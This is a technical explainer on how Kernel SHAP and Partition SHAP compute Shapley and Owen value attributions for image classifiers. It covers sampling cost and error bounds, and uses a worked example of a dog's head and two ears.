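# Kernel SHAP and Partition SHAP for image models: computation cost and faithfulness

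## What does a Shapley value say about a region of an image?

Kernel SHAP and Partition SHAP explain the output of an image classifier, a model that takes a picture and returns a score for each class it has learned, such as "speedboat" or "American egret". Both work without access to the model's internals. They hide parts of the picture, run the model on what is left, and use the changes in one class's score to calculate a number for each part. Software then draws these numbers as a heat map over the picture, where positive numbers mark parts that raised the score and negative numbers mark parts that lowered it.

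Kernel SHAP and Partition SHAP differ in how they choose which parts of an image to hide, so they can need different numbers of model runs, and they do not estimate exactly the same values. The choice between them depends on how much computation each needs and which gives the more faithful explanation, meaning one that better matches the model's behaviour. Both are based on the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a joint gain among the people who produced it, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953.

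SHAP is short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. Štrumbelj and Kononenko brought the Shapley value into machine learning in 2010, according to *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, but it spread widely only after Lundberg and Lee (2017) coined the name in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Their paper included Kernel SHAP, which works for any model, and faster algorithms for particular kinds of model, such as Linear SHAP and Deep SHAP. SHAP is also the name of a Python library, whose *API Reference* now lists Kernel, Partition, Permutation, Sampling, Tree, Deep, Gradient and Exact explainers, among others. Users don't have to choose one. In the library's own image tutorial, *Explain ResNet50 using the Partition explainer*, the code calls only the general interface, which then runs Partition SHAP. So the phrase "SHAP values" in a paper on images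 doesn't specify which algorithm was used, or even whether the numbers are Shapley values.

### An image as a cooperative game

A cooperative game consists of a set $N$ of $n$ players and a function $v$ that assigns a number $v(S)$ to every coalition (subset of players) $S$. This number is the gain the coalition's members can secure without the other players.

For an image, the players are regions, meaning sets of pixels that the method hides or shows as a unit. A region can be a single pixel, a square patch, a superpixel (a small area of similar neighbouring pixels) or, as *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) points out, the outline of a whole object. The coalition is the set of regions left visible. To find its value, the method keeps those regions, overwrites all other pixels with a masking value such as grey or a blurred copy of the picture, runs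 the model once on the result, and reads off the score of the class in question:

$$v(S) = f_y(x_S)$$

Here $x_S$ is the masked image and $f_y$ is the model's score for class $y$. Running the model once on a masked image is a forward pass. Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026) note in *Seeing Through Distractions* that the class $y$ stays fixed for all coalitions. If $y$ is "dog" and the model's top prediction for a half-hidden dog is "cat", the value of that coalition is still the dog score.

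*Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) gives an example with a picture of a brown bear. The value of a coalition is the probability the model gives to "brown bear", and the masking value is the average of 50 random images from the dataset.

Textbook games set $v(\varnothing) = 0$ because nobody gains anything when nobody takes part, and *TopoSHAP* (2026) does the same. An image model, however, still gives a completely masked picture some score for "dog". That score is $v(\varnothing)$, and Shapley values measure the regions' contributions relative to it.

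### The formula and its axioms

Start from the fully masked image and reveal the regions one at a time. Each time, credit the change in the score to the region just revealed. In another order the same region may bring a different change, because other regions are already visible when its turn comes. The Shapley value of a region is its change averaged over all $n!$ orders. Written over coalitions instead of orders, it is

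$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change from revealing region $i$ when exactly the regions in $S$ are already visible. The fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in $S$ come before $i$. Those regions can be ordered in $|S|!$ ways, and the remaining regions can follow $i$ in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways.

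Nagarajan and colleagues write the Shapley value as an average within each coalition size, followed by a plain average over the sizes. Each size therefore gets the same total weight, whether the picture is nearly empty or nearly complete. With 50 regions, half the total weight falls on pictures in which fewer than half of the regions are visible. These pictures often look unlike anything in the model's training data.

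Shapley started with the properties a fair division should have and proved that only one rule has all of them. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) lists four axioms, restated below for image regions.

- Efficiency: the values of all regions add up to the score of the full image minus the score of the fully masked one, $\sum_i \phi_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$.
- Symmetry: two regions that make the same change to every coalition get the same value. If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every $S$ that contains neither, then $\phi_i = \phi_j$.
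- Dummy: a region that never changes the score gets zero. If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every $S$, then $\phi_i = 0$.
- Linearity (Serrano's name is additivity): if one score is the sum of two others, a region's value for the sum is the sum of its values, $\phi_i(v + w) = \phi_i(v) + \phi_i(w)$. This covers a model that adds up the scores of two smaller models.

Serrano considers additivity the axiom with the least claim to fairness, more a mathematical convenience than a principle. H. P. Young showed in 1985 that additivity and the dummy axiom can both be replaced by the requirement that a player's value depend only on that player's own contributions to coalitions. Lundberg and Lee built on Young's version, so papers on SHAP often list local accuracy, consistency and missingness instead. Local accuracy is another name for efficiency. Consistency requires that if a model changes so that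 a region contributes at least as much as before to every coalition, the region's value must not fall. Missingness gives zero to features absent from the original input, so it has no effect on an ordinary image, where every region is present.

The theorem guarantees that there is a unique way to divide a given $v$ among the regions under the axioms. It does not determine how to segment the image, which masking value to use or which model score to explain. Changing any of these produces a different game with its own Shapley values, which satisfy the axioms equally well.

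### A dog's head and two ears

Suppose a picture has three regions, where A and B are a dog's ears and C is the rest of its head. The model's score for "dog" is 1 if C and at least one ear are visible, and 0 otherwise. The regions can be revealed in six orders, and in each order exactly one region raises the score from 0 to 1.

| Order of revealing | Change from A | Change from B | Change from C |
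|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

The coalition formula gives the same result. Adding ear A makes a difference only when the head (C) alone is visible, and that coalition has weight $1! \cdot 1!/3! = 1/6$. Adding the head makes a difference to {A} and to {B}, with weight 1/6 each, and to {A, B}, with weight 1/3, for a total of 2/3.

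These numbers also follow from the axioms, without averaging. The dog score can be built from three simpler scores: one that is 1 when A and C are both visible, one that is 1 when B and C are both visible, and one that is 1 only when all three regions are visible. It equals the first plus the second minus the third, because the first two add up to 2 when the whole image is visible. In the first score, B is a dummy and gets 0, so A and C get 1/2 each by symmetry and efficiency. In the second, B and C get 1/2 each for the same reason, and in the third, each region gets 1/3. By linearity, A gets $1/2 - 1/3 = 1/6$ and C gets $1/2 + 1/2 - 1/3 = 2/3$. Every game can be written as a weighted sum of scores like these, so the axioms determine its Shapley values uniquely.

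Hiding ear A in the full image does not change the score, because ear B is still visible. A test that hides one region at a time would therefore give both ears zero, even though hiding both drops the score to 0. The Shapley value gives each ear a credit of 1/6 because it includes cases in which the other ear has not yet appeared. It is an average over many partial images, so it does not predict how the score changes when a region is hidden in the full image, or the score when that region is shown alone, which is 0 for all three regions.

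Nagarajan and colleagues study what they call contextual distractors, which are regions that lower the class score when added to the otherwise complete image. Because a Shapley value is an average, it can still be positive for such a region if the region raises the score when fewer other regions are present.

### Logits and probabilities

The dog score of 0 or 1 is a simplification. A real classifier first computes a raw score for each class, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities between 0 and 1 that sum to 1 over all classes:

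$$p_y = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Either the probability or the logit can serve as $v$, and SHAP's tutorials differ. The ResNet50 tutorial uses a model from the Keras library, and Keras' *ResNet models* gives softmax as the default last step, so the Shapley values divide up a probability. SHAP's *Explain PyTorch MobileNetV2 using the Partition explainer* uses the model's raw outputs, which are logits. Both tutorials explain the same photograph of an egret, but in different units, and nothing in the heat maps shows the difference.

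A class's probability depends on the logits of all the classes, while its logit is computed for that class alone. A region that raises the "dog" logit by 1 and the "wolf" logit by 3 can therefore have a positive Shapley value for the dog logit and a negative one for the dog probability.

Probabilities also flatten out near 1. Suppose a model's log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, are 0 on the fully masked image, and one region adds 4 and another adds 8, whatever else is visible. Their Shapley values are 4 and 8 in log-odds but about 0.24 and 0.26 in probability, because either region alone raises the probability from 0.5 to at least 0.98 and leaves the other almost nothing to add. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) describes this compression and recommends explaining log-odds for such saturated outputs, which the SHAP library has a setting for. The paper also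 warns that this could do harm when the fully masked input has a probability close to zero. Its log-odds are then a very large negative number, and that one input can sway the whole explanation.

Even the sign of a feature's Shapley value can depend on whether the explained output is a probability, log-odds or a yes-or-no decision, as *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) found for a simple model. On an image with a fixed masking value, this can happen because converting log-odds to probability preserves the direction of each change in the score but not its size, so an average of rises and falls can change sign. Two studies that explain different scores therefore measure different things, even if they use the same model, image and algorithm.

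### Why nobody computes it exactly

The dog example had eight coalitions: the empty one, three single regions, three pairs and the full picture. In general, $n$ regions have $2^n$ coalitions, and the exact formula needs the score of every one. The same scores are used for every region, so computing all $n$ Shapley values takes $2^n$ forward passes in total. At a thousand forward passes a second, 20 regions take about 17 minutes, 30 regions take 12 days, and 50 regions take about 36,000 years. If each of the 50,176 pixels in a standard 224 by 224 input image is its own region, the number of coalitions has more than 15,000 digits.

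A better formula will not make exact Shapley values easy to compute in general. *ShapBPT* (2026) cites a proof that computing them is at least #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem in NP. Better guarantees exist for games in which a player always adds less as more players are present, or always adds more. Nagarajan and colleagues doubt that image models satisfy either condition, and the dog's head example violates both. Once the head is visible, a second ear adds less than the first did, but the head adds more when an ear is visible than when nothing is.

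Methods for images therefore evaluate only a small fraction of the $2^n$ coalitions. Kernel SHAP samples coalitions at random and estimates the Shapley values by regression on their scores. Partition SHAP uses only coalitions that fit a tree of progressively smaller regions, so it computes Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for players grouped in advance.

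## How does Kernel SHAP estimate Shapley values from samples?

Kernel SHAP turns the averaging into a regression problem. It fits one number per region so that, for each masked image, the numbers of the visible regions add up as closely as possible to the model's score. The fitted numbers are exactly the Shapley values if the regression covers every coalition and weights each one correctly, but they are estimates if it covers only a sample.

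### The algorithm

1. Divide the image into $M$ regions, usually superpixels. ($M$ is the $n$ of the Shapley formula.)
2. Run the model on the full image and on the fully masked one. The difference between the two scores is the total credit to divide.
3. Draw coalitions at random until the budget runs out. Write each one as a row of $M$ ones and zeros, with 1 for a visible region and 0 for a hidden one.
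4. For each row, overwrite the hidden regions with the masking value, run the model and record the class score.
5. Fit a weighted linear regression that predicts the scores from the rows.
6. Read off the coefficients. A region's coefficient is its estimated Shapley value, and all its pixels get the same colour in the heat map.

The regression in step 5 minimises

$$\sum_{S}\pi(|S|)\Bigl[v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr]^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i=v(N)-v(\varnothing)$$

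The constraint is the efficiency axiom: the attributions must sum to the change in output between the fully masked and the full image. The kernel $\pi$, which gives the method its name, sets the weight of a coalition with $s$ visible regions out of $M$:

$$\pi(s)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

For $s=0$ and $s=M$, the formula divides by zero, so the weight is infinite. The regression therefore has to match those two scores exactly, which the constraint ensures.

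Coalitions with one region visible or one region hidden have the largest weights. With 50 regions, each of these has a weight of 0.02, while a coalition with 25 visible regions has a weight of about $6\times10^{-16}$. The 126 trillion coalitions with 25 visible regions have a total weight only 8 percent as large as that of the 50 coalitions with one visible region. The basic version of Kernel SHAP draws coalitions with probabilities proportional to these weights and counts every drawn coalition equally in the regression, because weighting them again would apply the kernel twice.

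Lundberg and Lee proved that minimising the squared error weighted by this kernel, with no penalty on the coefficients, gives the Shapley values. While preparing their paper, they found that Charnes and colleagues had published an equivalent minimisation in econometrics in 1988.

The kernel's preference for extreme sizes seems to contradict the Shapley value, which counts all coalition sizes equally. Solving the regression over all coalitions shows that it doesn't:

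$$\phi_i=\frac{v(N)-v(\varnothing)}{M}+\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{v(S)}{s\binom{M}{s}}-\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{v(S)}{(M-s)\binom{M}{s}}$$

Here $s$ is the size of $S$, and the sums leave out the empty and full coalitions. The expression is the Shapley formula with its terms rearranged. A coalition's influence on a region's coefficient is its kernel weight times the distance between the region's entry in the row (1 or 0) and the row's average, $s/M$. That distance is $(M-s)/M$ for a visible region, which cancels the factor $M-s$ in the kernel, and $s/M$ for a hidden region, which cancels the factor $s$.

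Every score $v(S)$ appears in the formula for every region, so each forward pass contributes to all $M$ estimates. A method that measures the score change from one region at a time needs two passes for each measurement.

### The dog's head as a regression

In the example, the three regions are two ears, A and B, and the rest of the head, C. The score is 1 if C and at least one ear are visible. Six coalitions lie between the empty and the full one. With $M=3$, the kernel weight is $2/(3\cdot1\cdot2)=1/3$ for a coalition with one visible region and $2/(3\cdot2\cdot1)=1/3$ for a coalition with two, so all six have the same weight.

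The ears are interchangeable, so both get the same number, $a$. The constraint then leaves $1-2a$ for C.

| Visible regions | Model's score | Sum of attributions | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | $a$ | $a^2$ |
| B | 0 | $a$ | $a^2$ |
| C | 0 | $1-2a$ | $(1-2a)^2$ |
| A, B | 0 | $2a$ | $4a^2$ |
| A, C | 1 | $1-a$ | $a^2$ |
| B, C | 1 | $1-a$ | $a^2$ |

The errors add up to $12a^2-4a+1$, which is smallest at $a=1/6$. Each ear gets 1/6 and the rest of the head gets 2/3, the same values as in the average over all six orders.

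The coefficients are the exact Shapley values even though the fit is poor. At $a=1/6$ the squared errors still add up to 2/3, because no sum of separate contributions can reproduce a model that responds only when the head and an ear are both present.

### How LIME differs

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, also hides random sets of superpixels and fits a linear model to the scores, but it sets up the regression differently. It gives more weight to coalitions that resemble the full image, because it is meant to describe the model's behaviour near that image. It also adds a penalty that keeps the explanation simple, and it doesn't force the coefficients to add up to the change in the score. Lundberg and Lee call these choices heuristic and point out that they don't recover the Shapley values.

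For the dog's head, suppose that each hidden region halves a coalition's weight, which is a simplified version of LIME's weighting, and that the regression has no penalty. Fitting it to all eight coalitions gives each ear 2/9 and the rest of the head 8/9. These values add up to 4/3, but revealing the whole picture raises the score by only 1.

Lundberg and Lee's theorem requires a regression without a penalty, but the SHAP library's Kernel SHAP includes an optional penalty, as Covert and Lee (2020) note in *Improving KernelSHAP*. With the penalty switched on, the result can differ from the Shapley values even if the algorithm evaluates every coalition.

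### Why superpixels come first

A regression with $M$ unknowns and one constraint needs at least $M-1$ different coalitions to have a unique solution. For an image split into 50 superpixels, that minimum is 49 forward passes. If each pixel of a 224 by 224 image is its own region, the minimum is more than 50,000, and a usable estimate would need many more.

Cafagna, Rojas-Barahona and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Vision and Language Generative Models with Semantic Visual Priors*, also argue that sampling becomes too inaccurate to be useful with so many players. They add that grouping the pixels makes the explanation less detailed, and that a grid of square patches can cut across objects, so a single Shapley value may cover part of a dog and some grass.

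Using single pixels as regions is feasible for very small images. Lundberg and Lee ran both Kernel SHAP and LIME with 50,000 samples on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, and they set LIME to treat each pixel as a region.

The library's default budget for $M$ superpixels is $2M+2048$ samples, according to Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2023) in *Shaping Up SHAP*. This has room for all $2M$ coalitions with exactly one superpixel visible or exactly one hidden, plus 2,048 others. With up to 11 superpixels, the budget is enough to include every coalition, so the result is exact. For 50 superpixels, the budget is 2,148 samples, or about two of every trillion possible coalitions.

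### Sampling error

Suppose the budget in the dog example allows only two coalitions besides the full and empty ones. If the algorithm draws {A} and {C}, both scores are 0. The regression gives A and C nothing, and the constraint assigns all the credit to ear B. If it draws {A, C} and {B, C}, both scores are 1, and C gets all the credit. Neither result is close to 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, but both add up to 1 because the constraint holds for any sample. A correct total is therefore no evidence that the individual values are accurate.

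An estimator's error can come from bias or variance. Bias is the difference between the true value and the average estimate over many runs, and variance measures how much the estimates scatter around that average. Covert and Lee used Kernel SHAP to explain the same prediction from a census income dataset 250 times and found that almost all the error came from variance.

Covert and Lee also built a version of Kernel SHAP that is provably unbiased. The original regression estimates from the sample how often each pair of regions is visible together. That frequency doesn't depend on the model, so they used its exact value instead. But on four tabular datasets (tables of named features, such as age and income), the unbiased version needed 24 to 1,270 times as many samples as the original to reach the same accuracy.

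*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The sampling error in ordinary Kernel SHAP depends mainly on the part of the score that the linear fit misses, while the error in the unbiased version depends on the whole score, which is usually much larger than that part.

Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, pointed out that the open question of whether the original Kernel SHAP estimator is unbiased has no proper answer. A random sample may not determine a unique solution, for instance if it contains the same coalition over and over, and then there is no single estimate to average. They also proved that for large samples the errors follow a normal distribution whose width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so halving the error takes four times as many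 forward passes. In their example with four features, this formula already predicted the spread of the estimates well at 256 samples.

Because the estimates vary between runs, the same image, model and settings can produce different heat maps. Kelodjou and colleagues measured this variation on a tabular dataset of dry beans with 16 features. They explained one prediction 20 times with a sampling budget of 200, keeping the four most important features each time. The overlap between the 20 lists was 0.74, where 1 means identical lists. This measure is strict, since a tiny change in two values can swap the fourth and fifth features, but a reader who sees only the top few regions of a heat map faces the same problem.

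### The 2017 experiment and its rivals

The original evidence that Kernel SHAP uses samples efficiently comes from Lundberg and Lee's small experiment on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its input features and one that used only 3 of 100. They explained one prediction from each tree. For one feature in each, they repeated the estimate 200 times at every sample size and plotted the spread. Kernel SHAP gave more accurate estimates with fewer model evaluations than Shapley sampling, an older method that estimates each feature's Shapley value separately. LIME's values could differ considerably from the Shapley values.

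Two predictions from decision trees provide little evidence about image models. Kernel SHAP also used a penalty that favours zero coefficients, which helps considerably when 97 of 100 features are irrelevant.

The alternatives have improved since then. Permutation SHAP reveals all the regions one at a time in a random order, as in the definition of the Shapley value, and uses each intermediate score to compute the contributions of two regions, the one just revealed and the next. Mayer and Wüthrich compared it with Kernel SHAP in an example with 10 features. They ran each order forwards and backwards, and paired each of Kernel SHAP's coalitions with its opposite. One forward and backward run gave a more accurate estimate than one pair of coalitions, but it took 20 evaluations instead of 2, and Kernel SHAP was more accurate for the same number of evaluations.

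Permutation SHAP has an advantage over Kernel SHAP when the score is a sum of parts that don't interact, such as one for the dog and one for the background. A single ordering of the features then gives each part its exact total credit, and only the division within each part is uncertain. Kernel SHAP can misjudge both the totals and the division.

### Sampling in pairs

The most effective improvement to Kernel SHAP is to evaluate each sampled coalition along with its complement, in which the hidden regions are visible and the visible ones hidden. Every region is then visible in exactly half of the sampled images. Covert and Lee found that this made Kernel SHAP about nine times faster on average across their four datasets.

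The six intermediate coalitions of the dog example form three pairs. With a budget for two of them, the regression can give three results:

| Pairs in the sample | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A} with {B, C}, and {B} with {A, C} | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| {A} with {B, C}, and {C} with {A, B} | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| {B} with {A, C}, and {C} with {A, B} | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Average | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

Each result is still slightly wrong, but their average is exact. The remaining error comes from an interaction among all three regions, because the second ear adds nothing once the head and the first ear are visible. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that if no interaction in a model involves more than two regions, paired Kernel SHAP is exact as soon as the sample determines a unique solution. For 50 regions, 49 suitable pairs would be enough.

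Real image models are unlikely to be that simple, but pairing helps them too. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) proved that for any model, paired Kernel SHAP gives the same estimates as a regression that also includes a term for every pair of regions. With 50 regions, that larger regression would have 1,275 coefficients and need at least about that many samples. Paired Kernel SHAP gets the same estimates by fitting only 50 coefficients, and it can be run with far fewer samples.

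Mayer and Wüthrich prove that pairing never hurts, but they compare pairs with an equal number of single coalitions, which gives the paired version twice as many forward passes. Musco and Witter (2024) provide better evidence in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, where they compare their own estimator with and without pairing at equal sample sizes. Pairing reduced the squared error by a factor of roughly four or more in every setting. The SHAP library already samples in pairs.

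Fumagalli and colleagues also added terms for groups of three regions, which further improved the estimates when the budget was large enough. Their tests included image models with 9 to 16 regions, few enough to compute exact Shapley values for comparison. With 50 superpixels there are 19,600 groups of three, so a regression with all of them would need about ten times the library's default budget.

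### Choosing which coalitions to evaluate

Only a few coalitions have the largest weights, so the SHAP library tries to evaluate all of them before sampling at random. It works through the coalitions in layers. The first layer contains all coalitions with one region visible or one hidden, the second those with two visible or two hidden, and so on. The library evaluates a layer completely if the budget allows it and the layer's weight is large enough, then samples at random from the remaining coalitions.

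Kelodjou and colleagues give an example with 15 features and a budget of 1,200 samples. The library evaluates all 30 coalitions in layer 1 and all 210 in layer 2. It then spreads the remaining 960 samples over layers 3 to 7, although they would have been enough for all 910 coalitions in layer 3. Their variant, ST-SHAP, completes layer 3 and draws the last 50 samples from layer 4. If the budget runs out exactly when a layer is complete, nothing is random, so every run gives the same result.

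Results that are identical on every run can still be inaccurate. With only layer 1, ST-SHAP averages a region's effect when it is the only visible region and its effect when it is the only hidden one. It then adds the same correction to every region so that the total is right. These values explained 98 to 99 percent of the variation in the exact Shapley values on the Boston housing data, but only 2 percent on average for a random forest on credit card data.

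Cafagna and colleagues took coalitions strictly in order of weight and reported errors orders of magnitude smaller than with random sampling. However, their smallest sample contained an eighth of all possible coalitions, which would be about 140 trillion with 50 superpixels. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the strategy performs at ordinary sample sizes, where it never reaches images with about half of the superpixels visible.

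Musco and Witter's Leverage SHAP instead samples more mid-sized coalitions than Kernel SHAP does. It uses leverage scores, which measure how much a single row can influence a regression. Musco and Witter proved that in Kernel SHAP's regression, the row for a coalition of size $s$ has a score of $1/\binom{M}{s}$, so the scores for each size add up to the same total. The algorithm therefore picks a size uniformly at random, picks a random coalition of that size, and weights the regression to correct for the changed probabilities. With 50 regions, images with one region visible or one hidden make up 23 percent of the draws under Kernel SHAP's probabilities and 4 percent under Leverage SHAP's.

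In tests on eight tabular datasets, Leverage SHAP had roughly half the error of the library's Kernel SHAP. On the Communities dataset, with ten samples per feature, the mean squared error relative to the size of the Shapley values was 0.118 for basic Kernel SHAP, 0.023 for the library's version and 0.014 for Leverage SHAP. The models were decision trees, for which another algorithm can calculate exact Shapley values. No such algorithm exists for an image model with 50 superpixels, so nobody can measure the gain there directly.

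### Error bounds

Leverage SHAP also guarantees, with high probability, that the squared error of its fit is at most $1+\varepsilon$ times that of the best possible fit, using a number of samples that grows like $M\log M+M/\varepsilon$. The squared error of the attributions, relative to the size of the Shapley values, is then at most $\varepsilon\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the ratio of what the best linear fit leaves unexplained to what it explains. In the dog example, $\gamma$ is 2. The guarantee requires more samples when the regions interact more, and Musco and Witter found that actual errors also grew with $\gamma$.

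Such bounds had "remained elusive" for Kernel SHAP until *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* (Chen, Seshadri and colleagues, 2025) brought it and related methods into one framework. Chen and colleagues report that their methods gave consistently better results than the library's Kernel SHAP on two collections of small images, MNIST and CIFAR10.

Liu and colleagues then showed that a simple formula for the error becomes reliable if the number of samples grows like $M\log^4M$ for Kernel SHAP, or $M\log^2M$ for Leverage SHAP. Their estimator, EASE, uses part of the sampling budget for a pilot sample, which determines which coalition sizes to sample more. It had lower errors than existing methods in their experiments. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Provably Adaptive Linear Approximation for the Shapley Value and Beyond*, derive sharper bounds for unbiased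 estimators under a memory limit.

These results show how the required budget grows with the number of regions, but omit the constants needed to calculate it for a particular image. Covert and Lee's method instead estimates the error during the run. It measures how much estimates from several smaller samples vary and scales the result to the full sample. The algorithm can then stop once the largest standard deviation falls below, for example, 1 percent of the gap between the highest and lowest attributions. The same calculation gives a confidence interval for each region's attribution and an estimate of how many more forward passes are needed.

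## How does Partition SHAP work, and does it compute the same values?

Partition SHAP uses a fixed plan instead of random sampling. It splits the image in two, splits each part in two again, and so on to form a tree, then runs the model only on masked images that fit this tree. It does not compute the same values as Kernel SHAP. With more forward passes, Kernel SHAP's estimates approach the Shapley values, while Partition SHAP's approach the Owen values, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977 for games whose players belong to groups. The two sets of values are identical for some models, but for others they differ no matter how many forward passes the user runs.

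### The partition tree

A partition tree has the whole image at its root. Each region except the leaves has two children, called siblings, which cover it without overlapping. The leaves are the regions at the ends of the tree, which the algorithm never splits.

The usual choice for images is the axis-aligned tree, which halves each rectangle along its longer side, as Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2022) describe in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*. A 224 by 224 image becomes two rectangles of 112 by 224 pixels, then four squares of 112 by 112, and reaches single pixels after about 16 levels. These cuts depend only on the size of the image, so one may run through the middle of a dog's face. Other trees follow the colours and edges in the picture.

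### Orders that keep groups together

The Shapley value averages over all orders of revealing the regions, while the Owen value uses only orders that keep each group together. Once one member of a group appears, the rest must follow before any region outside the group. For three players in the groups {1, 2} and {3}, Wiese (2010), in *Applied cooperative game theory*, lists the permitted orders as 1-2-3, 2-1-3, 3-1-2 and 3-2-1. The orders 1-3-2 and 2-3-1 are excluded because player 3 comes between players 1 and 2.

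Written over coalitions, for $m$ groups and a region $i$ in group $G$ with $g$ members, the Owen value is

$$\Omega_i=\sum_{H}\sum_{S\subseteq G\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|H|!\,(m-|H|-1)!}{m!}\cdot\frac{|S|!\,(g-|S|-1)!}{g!}\,\bigl[v(Q_H\cup S\cup\{i\})-v(Q_H\cup S)\bigr]$$

$H$ runs over all sets of groups other than $G$, and $Q_H$ contains all the regions in the groups in $H$. The two fractions are Shapley weights, one for the order of the groups and one for the order of the regions within $G$. When region $i$ appears, every other group is therefore either completely visible or completely hidden, while the other regions in $G$ can be visible in any combination.

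According to *Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to ways of dividing credit in explainable AI, the underlying assumption is that some coalitions would never form in practice. This makes sense for political parties whose members vote as a bloc, but pixels don't form coalitions. For images, the reason to leave some coalitions out has to be that doing so saves forward passes, or that masked images with whole blocks visible look more natural than images with scattered holes.

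### The recursion

Partition SHAP applies this idea at every level of the tree. Let $Q$ be the set of pixels already visible, $T$ the part under consideration, and $T_1$ and $T_2$ its two children, with region $i$ inside $T_1$. *ShapBPT* gives the rule as

$$\Omega_i(Q,T)=\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,T_1)+\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q\cup T_2,T_1)$$

The calculation starts with $Q$ empty and $T$ equal to the whole image. The value of a region in $T_1$ is the mean of its value with the sibling $T_2$ hidden and its value with $T_2$ shown. The algorithm repeats this rule on $T_1$ until it reaches a leaf. There it measures the change in the score from revealing the leaf, $v(Q\cup T)-v(Q)$, and divides this evenly among the leaf's pixels if it has more than one.

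The appendix of *ShapBPT* derives the rule, which its authors had not found in earlier publications, in three steps:

1. Generalise the Shapley value to a game in which a set $Q$ of players is always present. Every contribution is then measured on top of $Q$.
2. Rewrite the Owen value as a weighted average of these Shapley values within region $i$'s own group, where $Q$ is each possible set of other groups in turn. The weight of a set $H$ is $1/\bigl(m\binom{m-1}{|H|}\bigr)$.
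3. Replace the Shapley value within the group with another Owen value, so that a group can itself consist of groups.

In a tree with two children per part, $m=2$ at every step. The only other group is the sibling, which is either absent or present. Each case has weight 1/2, which gives the rule above.

The recursion is equivalent to tossing a coin at every cut to decide which of the two children to reveal first. A region's Owen value is its average contribution over all the resulting orders. A tree with $n$ leaves has $n-1$ cuts, so it permits $2^{n-1}$ orders. For eight regions, that is 128 of the 40,320 orders that the Shapley value averages over.

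Partition SHAP also evaluates each region with far fewer combinations of the others. In a balanced tree with eight regions, region 1 might have region 2 as its sibling, the pair {3, 4} one level up and the block {5, 6, 7, 8} above that. Each of these three groups is either fully visible or fully hidden, so region 1 has $2^3=8$ possible contexts, each with a weight of 1/8. The Shapley value uses all 128 subsets of the other seven regions.

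### Two trees for the same dog

In the dog's head example, the score is 1 only if the head (C) and at least one ear (A or B) are visible.

Suppose the first cut separates the two ears from the rest of the head, giving the tree {A, B}, C. The rest of the head has two contexts, both ears hidden or both shown. Revealing it adds 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so C gets 1/2. Ear A has four contexts:

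| Visible before ear A | Change from A |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| B | 0 |
| C | 1 |
| B and C | 0 |

Each context has a weight of 1/4, so A gets 1/4, and so does B.

Now suppose the first cut separates ear B from everything else, giving the tree {A, C}, B. Ear B has only two contexts, with A and C both hidden or both shown. It adds nothing in either, so it gets 0. Ear A has the same four contexts as before and still gets 1/4. The rest of the head adds 1 when at least one ear is visible, which happens in three of its four contexts, so it gets 3/4.

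| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Owen value, tree {A, B}, C | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Owen value, tree {A, C}, B | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |

The two ears are interchangeable, but the second tree gives one a quarter of the credit and the other none, only because of where the cut falls. A reader of that heat map could easily conclude that the model ignores ear B.

All three rows use the same model and the same eight scores, and only the weights differ. With more regions, the Owen value also leaves out some scores. In a tree with the pairs {A, B} and {C, D}, it never uses the four coalitions that contain exactly one region from each pair.

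### When the two values agree

The difference comes from the simple scores whose weighted sum makes up every game. Each score is 1 when all the regions in some set $T$ are visible and 0 otherwise. Its weight measures how much the regions in $T$ interact beyond what their smaller subsets explain.

*Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (He, Shan and Zhou, 2025) gives both values in this form. The Shapley value divides each weight equally among the regions in $T$. The Owen value first divides it equally among the groups that have members in $T$, then divides each group's share equally among those members. In a binary tree, each cut that separates some members of $T$ from others gives each side half of the weight that reaches the cut.

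If $T$ contains one region, both rules give that region the full amount. If it contains two, both rules give each region half, wherever the tree separates them. The rules can differ only when $T$ has three or more members. For example, if the tree separates one region from two others, Partition SHAP gives that region 1/2 and the others 1/4 each, while the Shapley value gives each of the three 1/3.

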